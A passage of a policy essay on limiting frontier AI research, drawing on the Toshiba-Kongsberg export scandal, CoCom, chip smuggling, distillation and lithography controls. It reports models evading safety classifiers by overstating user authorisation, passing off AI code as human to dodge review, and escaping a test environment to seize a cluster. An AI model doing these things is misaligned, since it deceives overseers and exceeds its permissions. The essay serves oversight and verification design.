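Lambert thought the limit had far more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. The system card gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not doubled the company's pace of progress, so the model did not meet the company's threshold for dangerous automated research. Yet Anthropic considered the model too useful to let outsiders apply it fully to frontier research.

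A limit with a commercial motive can still be useful, and there is a case for more caution with developers whose safeguards are unknown. But the classifier blocks requests by subject, regardless of the developer's safeguards, so it stops careful and reckless rivals alike. A rule that fitted Anthropic's stated reason would give fuller access to developers who could show that they were careful. Anthropic already does something similar through programmes that verify organisations working in cybersecurity and the life sciences. An independent body should decide which developers qualify, because otherwise Anthropic would be deciding which of its competitors were responsible enough to compete with it.

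Critics also worried, according to Understanding AI, that the restrictions would keep academics from testing the model properly or doing AI research in the public interest. Lambert argued that the few people outside the leading companies who understand how to build these systems are important to keeping the technology safe. Secrecy made this objection much stronger, because a researcher who measured Fable's abilities could have been measuring the safeguard's effects without knowing it.

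A limit that affects only 0.03% of Anthropic's traffic could still affect a much larger share of the requests from some organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, each with average traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. If those organisations were ten times as active as the average customer, it would have affected 3%. Either figure is large enough to disrupt a small laboratory whose main work is training models. The visible fallback fixes the problem of unreliable measurements but still leaves such a laboratory with a weaker tool than its work requires.

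Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, he proposed that the leading company stop using its best model for frontier AI work but let everyone else use it. He thought the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

He was right that a limit on outsiders does not slow the leader. Anthropic's engineers could keep using Mythos to build its successor, and METR's later estimate suggests that their progress was speeding up. Restricting everyone except the leader makes sense only if the aim is to delay rivals, or to preserve a lead that the leader will later use to slow down safely.

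Howard's alternative would not freeze the frontier either. Other companies could use the top model to train a better one, and the frontier would move when they succeeded. The new leader would then have to stop using its own model for AI research, but the old leader could resume its research with the new model. The rule might slow research somewhat and would spread its benefits more widely. It would also give each leader a reason to keep its best model unreleased, so that the model did not top any ranking. No company is likely to accept such a rule alone. But the proposal does restrict the research that matters most, the work inside the leading companies.

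### Rules for developers' own use

Companies already control how they use their own models, mainly to keep the models from misbehaving. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes a review before the company starts using a new model internally, automated monitoring of that use, and classifiers that can block a model's actions. The company also reviews code changes before accepting them. These measures address the risk that a model deceives its users or damages systems, but they do not restrict how much research a well-behaved model may do.

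While testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model, in rare cases, working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The June system card describes Claude trying to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. Any rule that treats AI work differently from human work will depend on correct labels showing which is which.

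European law barely covers purely internal research. The EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. Once the Act covers a model with systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development as well as its use. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life.

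A model that a company never sells is harder to classify. The Act's explanatory text excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product to others. A model that writes most of the code for next year's commercial model looks fairly essential, but a company could argue that it is not.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of these risk assessments, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a broadly similar approach to large developers. Anthropic has written a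 single compliance framework for both the California law and the European code.

The California law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people after a model escapes its developer's control. A company that used automation to double its pace of research would not have caused such an incident. It would have to explain how it was managing the danger of losing control, but it could keep accelerating. The law is therefore mainly useful for gathering information that a future limit could draw on.

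### What a licence for internal research could look like

A government that wanted to go further could require a licence for certain uses of AI inside a frontier company. It could not practically review each experiment, since automated researchers might start thousands in a day. American export officials had a similar problem with companies that repeatedly shipped the same goods to the same foreign buyers. They offered a distribution licence, which covered many shipments if the exporter kept records, ran its own compliance programme and accepted audits.

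A research licence could work in much the same way, with the company getting permission for a programme of work and not for each job. It might contain terms like these:

- **Scope.** The licence names the models that may do research, the clusters they may use and the share of the company's compute they may take up.
- **Free uses.** AI may write and test ordinary code, and run small experiments, without special approval.
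- **Reserved decisions.** A named employee must approve any experiment above a set size, any change to how the company trains its next model, and any increase in the AI's permissions.
- **Records.** The company logs who or what started each job and what it was for, in a form that the AI systems doing the research cannot alter.
- **Suspension.** Permission for the reserved work lapses if the company finds that a model has evaded its controls, or if progress passes an agreed rate.
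- **Expiry.** The licence ends after six months or when a much more capable model comes into use, whichever is sooner.

Suppose a company's AI system proposes a new training method. The system is allowed to write the code and test the method on eight chips. Before it can repeat the test on 1,000 chips, it has to submit the results to a named researcher, who signs the approval and records the reasons. Before the company uses the method in its next frontier model, a second person who did not work on the experiment has to agree. An auditor could later examine every large job and a random sample of the small ones.

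This would slow the steps where an AI system could do the most without supervision, without affecting most of the coding. It improves on the Soviet end-use statement because the regulator and the company are in the same country, so a court can punish a false record. It also improves on the Fable classifier because the company knows what its own experiments are for and does not have to guess from a few lines of text.

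The hardest boundary to draw is between safety research and capabilities research. A company that wanted to avoid the reserved category could describe a training experiment as a study of how models learn to be honest, and the description might be true. Requiring the same approval for all large experiments, whatever their stated purpose, would remove the incentive to mislabel them. It would also delay useful safety work. A fast approval route for safety research could reduce the delay, but only if someone outside the company decided which projects qualified.

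To keep approval from becoming a formality, the licence would also need to limit how many decisions each person could make, which would restrict the pace of research. A company could respond by hiring more reviewers, and then at least more people would understand what the machines were doing.

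## Detecting violations and leaks

Even careful licence conditions do little good if nobody notices when a company breaks them. In the most notorious breach of the machine-tool controls, two respected companies lied to their governments about what they were selling. More than four years passed before any official heard about it, and by then the machines were running in a Soviet shipyard.

### The Soviet order

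Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, dates the start of the affair to autumn 1979, when a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, dates the request to early 1980 and links it to the American spy John Walker, whose ring had warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

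Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four propeller mills for about $17 million. Each stood two storeys high and could move along nine axes at once. Wicken puts each machine's weight at 100 to 120 tonnes, while King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts it at more than 220,000 kilograms. The larger figure may be pounds mislabelled as kilograms, since 100 tonnes is about 220,000 pounds.

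The Soviet negotiators insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, and that both companies supply equipment above the permitted standard. Kongsberg, whose data division was losing money and facing closure, accepted and signed its contract on 24 April 1981. Wicken values the contract at about $2 million, but King's College London puts Kongsberg's share at $10.4 million, which is suspiciously close to the value of a later Toshiba sale.

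A much larger trading house, C. Itoh, then took over as broker. According to Wicken, Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of Japanese export officials. Wrubel counts five contracts, which covered the mills, the controllers, spare parts, service and finder's fees for Wako Koeki.

In May 1981 Toshiba Machine asked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for permission to export a different model, the TDP 70/110. It said this machine had two axes and would help improve an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was selling the two-axis version of its NC-2000 controller. Both governments approved the exports.

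The sources differ on how extensive the disguise was. According to Toshiba's own investigators, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, the companies altered the mills to a lower standard before shipping them, and Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. Wicken says only that Kongsberg delivered a nine-axis controller under the name of a two-axis one.

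The four nine-axis mills went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984. Toshiba Machine also sold the yard four smaller five-axis mills for $10.7 million, this time without Kongsberg, and described them as drilling machines. All eight were probably running by the end of 1984. American officials first assumed that the nine-axis mills were cutting submarine propellers. Wrubel reports that they later thought the five-axis mills were cutting those propellers and the nine-axis mills were for aircraft carriers.

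### The insider and the denials

Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, a Mr Kumagai, eventually lost his job. He reportedly threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and nobody did. In December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. The Christian Science Monitor says the letter went to MITI.

Pentagon officials told Wrubel's sources that they had instead pieced the sale together from a series of clues. King's College London mentions another version, in which the clues included quieter Soviet submarines. These accounts may all be partly true. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer whose name the agency has withheld dates the first intelligence to early or mid-1986, after the letter.

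MITI investigated by asking Toshiba Machine, whose staff destroyed documents and lied, apparently with their president's approval. In March 1986 the ministry reported "no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports", according to a chronology by Timewell, a Japanese company. The United States then showed Japan some of its intelligence, and Japan denied the allegation. In December a senior Pentagon official, Fred Iklé, took better evidence to Tokyo, but the Japanese government rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba.

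Norway was slow to act as well. After American officials raised the matter at a CoCom meeting in January 1987, the Norwegian trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications, which were the false documents, and found no sign of a breach. The defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later explained that earlier American warnings had been about "wolves where there were no wolves".

Norwegian police searched Kongsberg's files on 21 March 1987 and soon confirmed the sale. According to *The Christian Science Monitor*, *The Washington Times* had broken the story the day before, while Wrubel credits a Detroit newspaper's report of 27 April. Tokyo police searched Toshiba Machine on 30 April, 16 months after Kumagai's letter and six years after Kongsberg signed its contract.

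### The penalties

Because of the delay, Japan's three-year limit on prosecuting export offences had passed, and nobody stood trial for selling the mills. Prosecutors instead charged Toshiba Machine and two of its managers over parts and software that the company had supplied afterwards. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen and gave the managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The fine was about $15,700, less than 0.1% of the value of the mills.

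MITI had already imposed a much heavier penalty by barring Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company more than $100 million in business. MITI also banned C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months and reprimanded Wako Koeki. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the chairman and president of its parent company, which said it had known nothing.

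In Norway, breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in itself, so police could charge Kongsberg's sales manager, Bernard John Green, only with giving false information to the trade ministry. After a wider investigation, they charged three people in October 1987. The government closed Kongsberg's trading company and barred those involved from working for Kongsberg again.

The United States punished both groups of companies too. In 1987 the Pentagon stopped giving them new contracts without special approval, and Tech Monitor reported that they had lost their blanket permission to buy sensitive American goods. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, but the law Congress passed in August 1988 was narrower. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and excluded their parent companies from US government contracts, with exceptions to both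 bans.

### Kongsberg's other controllers

The Norwegian police then examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974, and concluded that 112 of the sales broke CoCom's rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* gives the total as 140 and ends the period in 1984. Most of the controllers went first to manufacturers in other Western countries, which attached them to their own machines and exported the machines. Wicken names Sweden, France, Italy and West Germany as well as Japan. The police also found signs that American companies had made illegal sales, and passed the information to Washington.

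The figure of 112 includes many minor breaches. Kongsberg sold 32 of the controllers before CoCom's members agreed in 1976 how the rules applied to computerised models, and the police did not blame it for those sales. Another 55 could steer three axes. Governments commonly licensed such controllers, but Kongsberg never applied for the licences. Seven more could steer four axes, though witnesses said Kongsberg had fitted them to a three-axis machine.

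Wicken estimates that only 17 of the controllers gave Soviet industry something the rules were meant to keep from it. Four went to Toshiba Machine and ten to a French manufacturer, Forest Line. The other three went to a plant in Volgodonsk, which also received a repair shop that may have allowed Soviet engineers to upgrade simpler controllers.

The French milling machines used more of the most advanced controllers than the Japanese ones did. Toshiba employees at the Baltic shipyard had seen a French machine, made by Forest Line, cutting what they called a "very twisted propeller". Some of them later cited this to justify Toshiba's sale, arguing that other countries were breaking the rules too.

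### Where officials could have caught it

Licensing staff had the first chance to detect the violation. The model that Toshiba Machine named in its application did not appear in its sales brochures. A machine-tool engineer might also have asked why a power utility needed such an enormous machine, but nobody at MITI did. Nomos Corporation's *Japan's Strategic Trade Controls* describes a licensing system that relied largely on trust, with about 40 staff for all of Japan's strategic trade. Norway had six staff, and the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

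Kongsberg found Norway's ministry even easier to satisfy. In 1977 Kongsberg had given officials a list of its products, with a note that the NC-2000 was not subject to the embargo. Its later applications referred to the list and left out how many axes each controller could steer. If the form had required that number, Kongsberg would have had to disclose it or sign a false figure.

Officials also expected the wrong kind of offender. Wicken says that Norwegian officials expected small companies to smuggle goods through third countries, so they trusted a large state-owned manufacturer to police itself. American enforcement figures fit that expectation. In a little over two years from 1982, the United States uncovered 2,851 attempts at illegal sales, worth $177 million in total and about $62,000 on average. By comparison, Toshiba Machine's eight mills were worth about $28 million in total.

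Customs officers in both countries checked only the papers. A physical inspection might have exposed a controller with the wrong capabilities. But if the companies really had altered the mills before shipping, an officer who tested one at the port could have found that it matched its licence.

An inspector visiting the buyer would have been harder to deceive. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips in 18 months to install the first four mills, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. No Japanese or Norwegian official seems to have accompanied the installers. An inspector who asked to see the machine at work in the power utility would probably not have found it there, and could then have asked where it was.

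Service records offered repeated chances to detect the violation. The contract provided for five years of service and spare parts, so Toshiba Machine had to keep sending parts, software and people to support mills it had never admitted selling. Someone who compared those shipments with the licence could have noticed that the software was for a nine-axis machine, while the licence was for a two-axis one. The later shipments were also the only ones recent enough to prosecute.

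An informant finally exposed the sale, but he was a dismissed employee with a grievance who had reportedly asked for money. Many other people must have known about it, yet neither government gave them a reason or a safe way to report it.

Shared intelligence was the last chance to detect the violations, and the CIA officer's account explains why it worked badly. An agency can have strong evidence of a company's guilt without being able to prove it in court, and officials often confuse the two. One Pentagon official wanted the CIA to report only what it could prove to a judge. Another at first refused to believe that Kongsberg was involved, because he knew the company. Japan let the suspected company answer the accusation.

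A second Toshiba case in 1987 ended without a clear answer. The CIA and its military counterpart found "strong—but not conclusive" evidence that the parent company had been transferring microelectronics to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan promised a complete investigation and, within about two months, denied any wrongdoing.

### How AI capability leaks

Toshiba Machine had to move eight large machines by ship and then send engineers. AI capability can leave a company by several routes, most of which produce less evidence than this did.

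- **Stolen weights.** An intruder or an employee copies the model. The company still has its own copy, so nothing is missing. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state.
- **Distillation.** A competitor copies a model's abilities through its answers. Each request can look like ordinary use.
- **Chips.** A buyer gets restricted chips through a reseller in a third country, or rents time on chips in a foreign data centre, which may be legal.
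- **Staff.** Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. A contract can forbid them to take documents, but they can't forget which experiments failed.
- **Published methods.** A company or university describes a new technique openly. This usually breaks no rule.
- **Covert research.** A group develops forbidden methods itself, with no need for anyone else's secrets.

Officials have a chance of catching the first three through network logs, customer accounts and sales records. They could reduce the harm from publication by reviewing papers beforehand, though this would hurt science. It is hard to see how they could detect ideas that someone carries to a new job.

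### The scale of distillation and chip smuggling

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. That is an average of only about 670 exchanges per account across the three companies, which a busy programmer could easily reach. In one case, a network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

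These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, and they cover only the campaigns it noticed. They don't show how much ability the copying transferred, since a million well-chosen exchanges could transfer more than ten million routine ones. But they suggest that distillation is happening on far too large a scale to be the work of a few curious engineers.

Some of Anthropic's best evidence came from the pattern of use, which no single request would have revealed. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

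Estimates of chip smuggling are much less precise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. By Barnett's figures, 10,000 chips would be barely enough for one frontier training run, while 140,000 would be enough for at least one large run if a single company could collect them in one place. A range this wide gives officials little idea whether enforcement is working.

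In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and that the shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Toshiba had similarly disguised its exports by calling them "drilling machines."

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over the diversion of servers with advanced chips to China, and alleged that they had used thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the allegation is true, counting servers during a site visit is not enough. Inspectors would have to switch on a random selection of machines and check that each contained the right chips.

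IFP wants the US government to track where American chips are sold, and intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power without a foreign government's cooperation. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, partly to develop verification technology. Toshiba's "two-axis" mills passed export review partly because too few officials knew what to ask.

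### Verifying a limit on research

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms for checking whether people are obeying restrictions on AI research. It assumes an international agreement that forbids some of this research, but many of the mechanisms would also work for a national rule. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, twelve are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, and five are for checking what known chips are doing. The remaining three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading, which makes violations less likely.

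#### Finding secret projects

Whistleblowers come first on the list of ways to detect secret projects. Scher suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme might have brought Kumagai forward sooner, or persuaded a Toshiba engineer with a better reputation to come forward. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which could matter to someone working on a state's secret project.

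Officials could also interview researchers, search premises and use ordinary intelligence methods. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state, which that state cannot refuse. No government has requested one, perhaps because accusing another state is politically risky. Scher also includes lie detectors, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

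In a sting operation, investigators pose as customers or recruiters. A sting would have suited the Kongsberg case, because the company sold forbidden controllers to several manufacturers. An investigator posing as a Soviet buyer's agent could have asked for a five-axis controller with papers describing it as a two-axis model. For AI, an investigator might offer to rent chips for a forbidden experiment and see who accepts.

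#### Monitoring declared companies

The simplest measures for declared companies are records and signed statements. A company would keep its meeting notes, code changes and computing logs, and show them to inspectors on request. At least five employees from different divisions might also have to declare that no forbidden research was under way. Signatures alone are weak evidence. Toshiba Machine, for example, sent MITI false statements stamped with its president's seal. But it is harder to get five people to sign a false statement than one when each signer risks prison.

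Full-time auditors would be more intrusive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor inside an AI company could compare what managers say with what researchers are doing, much as an official at the Baltic yard could have compared the mill with its licence. The auditor would need to understand the research, and people who do are scarce and expensive.

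AI systems could do much of the work of reading code and experiment logs. In Scher's version, a system would examine all of a company's code and logs and report only possible violations to inspectors, so the company could keep its other secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the system had been given all the code and that nobody had manipulated or sabotaged it. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in code, but they want those tools to work, while a company under inspection may want the system to fail.

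Automated review is attractive because it can cover every job. Suppose a company runs 10,000 research jobs a month and 20 of them are forbidden. An auditor who reads a random 1% has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and reading 10% raises the chance to about 88%. An AI reviewer that reads everything and recognises each forbidden job half the time would almost certainly catch at least one, if its mistakes were independent. But if the company had found a disguise that always worked, it could hide all 20 from the reviewer.

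Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared research doesn't explain. This is like noticing that a submarine has become quieter and asking why. Scher treats an unexplained improvement only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict how much a given change in training should improve a model. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

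#### Checking what chips are doing

The third group would monitor what chips are used for, as if inspectors could see what each mill was cutting. The machine-tool controls had little like this. Inspectors might review the code for large training runs, screen the text going into and out of running models, or judge what kind of work a chip is doing from its power and memory use. A stricter version would let chips run only approved models.

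Most of the technical tools for detecting and preventing violations are not ready. Power and memory use may help distinguish training a model from running one, but a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one. Methods for proving which data were used to train a model need more research. The nearest precedent for chips that accept only approved models is copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record.

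Inspecting training runs on large, known clusters for undeclared methods could be valuable even if secret laboratories exist. If inspectors watched all the large clusters, a group that had developed an algorithm on a few hidden chips would have to either reveal it or not use it at scale.

The table compares the clues in the Toshiba case with their nearest equivalents for AI research. The last column is a judgement based partly on Scher's.

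| Clue in the Toshiba case | Equivalent for AI research | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| An insider's letter | Protected, paid whistleblowing | Yes |
| A model missing from the catalogue | Expert review of research plans | Partly: effects of research are hard to predict |
| Service and travel records | Logs of code, experiments and computing | Mostly, if outsiders can check that they are complete |
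| A mill in the wrong building | Resident auditors and surprise inspections | Yes in principle, but companies or states must admit them |
| Secret intelligence | Intelligence on suspected projects | Yes, though small projects are hard to find |
| None | Automatic checks on what chips compute | No |

IFP's plan addresses the last row. It proposes that a consortium of government and industry build prototypes, test them on real hardware and eventually build a data centre whose activities outsiders can verify. That is a sensible use of money, because governments would need the equipment before they could rely on an agreement. But governments could introduce most of the measures that could have caught Toshiba sooner, because they need no new technology.

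### Researchers that can be copied

All these mechanisms become harder to use as AI takes over the research. Today a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips, and investigators can notice when a dozen specialists disappear from public life. Scher points out that once AI models can do the work, a secret project needs only chips, because it can run copies of the models instead of hiring researchers. Some capable models may be small enough to run on ordinary computers.

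Automation also removes potential informants. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 human researchers then has an 87% chance of being reported within a year. If ten people and a large number of AI models do the same work, the chance falls to about 10%.

The 1% figure is a guess, but the Toshiba case makes it look reasonable or even too high. If 30 people knew about the sale from the signing of the contract until Kumagai's letter, they kept the secret for about 140 person-years before one of them revealed it. Conspiracies that nobody reported are missing from the record, so the true rate could be lower.

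The counterargument is that AI systems are much easier to monitor than people. A company can record everything a model reads and writes, rerun the model under the same conditions to see whether it behaves the same way, and suspend every copy at once. Scher notes that monitoring AI closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

This argument is strong where the company cooperates or inspectors control the logs. At a declared company, automation might make the research easier to supervise than it was when people discussed their ideas in person. But the logs have to be trustworthy. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A model that can take over a cluster might also be able to alter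 the records kept there, so inspectors would need copies that it can't reach.

The argument does not help with a secret data centre, where the people in charge can keep perfect logs without showing them to anyone. Scher considers these sites the hardest problem. Investigators would have to rely on chip sales, electricity use, intelligence gathering and the few people who knew about the site.

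## Getting allies and rivals to apply the same limits

If a limit on AI research applies in only one country, the research can continue in another, and inspections in the first country won't detect it. CoCom's members had the same problem with machine tools, since a Soviet buyer who could not get a milling machine from Ohio could try Stuttgart, Milan or Osaka. They needed a common list of restricted tools and a way to stop one another from making too many exceptions to it.

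### How CoCom's members decided

CoCom relied on its members' goodwill, and OTA reports that they kept its work highly confidential. West German officials thought a formal treaty would probably destroy CoCom, because national parliaments would have to debate the embargo in public.

American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. Under an American law, the Battle Act, countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states could lose their aid, though no administration ever cut off aid under it. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but European and Japanese officials still thought CoCom useful. It could give Japan, for example, an excuse to refuse when China or the Soviet Union pressed for something sensitive.

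The industrial list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell items on the first part without CoCom's permission, to sell items on the second only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used items on the third. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed machine asked its own government, which could ask CoCom's delegates in Paris for an exception. The delegates considered these requests every week, and one objection was enough to block a sale.

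CoCom's members blocked very few of the sales they were asked to approve. They refused 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. Yet about half of all requests in the 1970s were for sales by American companies, mostly because they led the world in computers. The figures probably make CoCom look looser than it was, since companies had little reason to propose a sale they expected to be refused, and governments often settled awkward cases in private. A member could also declare a national interest and go ahead despite an objection. One State Department official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years.

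Each government interpreted the list's entries for itself, and the machine-tool entries could easily be read in different ways. For example, a mill might have five axes but move only two at once with the controller supplied. One official could classify it as a two-axis machine, while another could classify it as a five-axis machine because a better controller would let it move all five at once.

Commercial interests affected how countries interpreted the export rules. About a third of West Germany's machine-tool exports went to communist countries, so a strict interpretation hurt German manufacturers more than American ones. American executives told OTA that French, German and Japanese competitors often evaded the rules with their governments' help, but most of their evidence was anecdotal.

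The allies, in turn, complained about American re-export rules. A French company had to apply to the US Commerce Department before reselling something it had bought under an American licence, just as an American company would. The United States was also the slowest member to answer other countries' requests for exceptions. CoCom's procedures called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, but some American officials did not know about the deadline. Some foreign companies suspected that Washington was delaying their sales to help American competitors, though the cumbersome American review process could explain the delays just as well.

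### From Toshiba to the end of CoCom

The Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal showed that weak enforcement in one country could undermine a common list. In 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, and Norway passed a law that made breaking its strategic export rules a crime in itself. In January 1988 senior officials from the member countries met at Versailles and agreed to shorten the list and enforce what remained more strictly and evenly.

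Political change then overtook these reforms. In June 1990, before the members had finished their shorter core list, they relaxed the rules on machine tools, computers and telecommunications equipment. They stopped treating Hungary as a restricted destination in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Western governments were sending aid to Russia and wanted its help in keeping weapons from other countries. They could not easily ask for that help while running a committee meant to deny Russia technology. The members agreed in November 1993 to close CoCom, and it ended on 31 March 1994.

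CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more than 40 members, including Russia. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a think tank overview, explains that the group adds controls only by consensus, so Russia's membership limits what it can add. CoCom also required unanimity, but when its members disagreed about a proposed exception, the machine could not be exported. Under Wassenaar, each country decides on its own sales, and disagreement about a proposed control blocks the control. An international body for AI research would likewise have to either forbid new methods until every member approved them, which would let one member hold up useful work, or allow them until every member agreed to a ban, which would let one member keep a dangerous method legal.

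### Foreign availability

Foreign availability means a buyer can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls. The test in American export law is whether the alternative is good enough and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective.

An export control denies a buyer only the difference between the best item it covers and the best item the buyer can get elsewhere. Suppose the United States bans sales of a grinder accurate to one micrometre. If a Swiss company sells one accurate to 1.2 micrometres, the buyer loses very little. If the best alternative is accurate only to five micrometres, the ban could matter a lot. Quantity matters too, because a Swiss factory that makes ten grinders a year can't quickly replace an order for a hundred.

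Switzerland and Sweden never joined CoCom, and both sold some of the goods on its lists. Neither wanted a serious quarrel with the members, so they cooperated informally, though unpredictably. The United States could also lose sales to other CoCom members. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French company eventually got the contract, so the refusal only delayed the Soviet purchase.

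### Machines that make chips

Chip-making equipment is the closest modern equivalent of advanced machine tools, and far fewer companies can supply it. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, reports that ASML also ships 90% of immersion machines, an older kind that uses deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water.

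China has no EUV machines. The Dutch government has blocked their export since 2019, at the request of the first Trump administration. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict some immersion machines as well, but the Netherlands did not extend its controls to all the advanced models until September 2024. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. They accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024, or about 90 machines.

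Chinese factories can also keep their existing machines running. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that American toolmakers may not service equipment in restricted Chinese plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have leverage even over machines already sold, because they could stop the servicing and let the machines wear out.

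Chinese companies can make chips close to the frontier with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times. The chipmaker SMIC has sold "7-nanometre" chips since 2022. Its next process, at 5 nanometres, may cost 40–50% more than its Taiwanese equivalent, and as few as 20% of the chips may work. SMIC has also been testing a Chinese-made immersion machine. IAPS says China has matched foreign equipment only in simpler steps, such as packaging and testing chips.

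The two think tanks agree that China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, but Fedasiuk and Torres think it could soon make far more. They calculate that the machines China bought in 2024 alone could process several million silicon wafers a year. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, wants 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. At only ten good dies per wafer, that would take 160,000 wafers. Something other than a lack of lithography machines must therefore be holding Huawei back, perhaps poor yields or shortages of memory and packaging, which the American Enterprise Institute also calls bottlenecks. More lithography controls might do less in the short run than the report suggests.

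The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, to make allies' rules as strict as American ones. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors, allied companies have been filling orders that American toolmakers had to refuse. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would give allies 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. It could claim authority over a Dutch machine because of the American technology inside it, such as the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in California. CoCom's members resented much the same claim in the 1970s.

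An early draft of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have required officials to seek a policy of denying allied companies servicing licences. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a narrower version that still requires licences for servicing but no longer presumes that officials will refuse them.

The narrower bill did not satisfy the Dutch. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to The Next Web, though the company expected about 20% in 2026 even without the bill. In late November the Dutch trade minister told parliament about efforts with France, Germany and the European Commission to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the Netherlands would consider countermeasures with the EU if it passed. On the eve of a technology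 summit on 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in a quarrel between allies, but the Dutch foreign ministry had already called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

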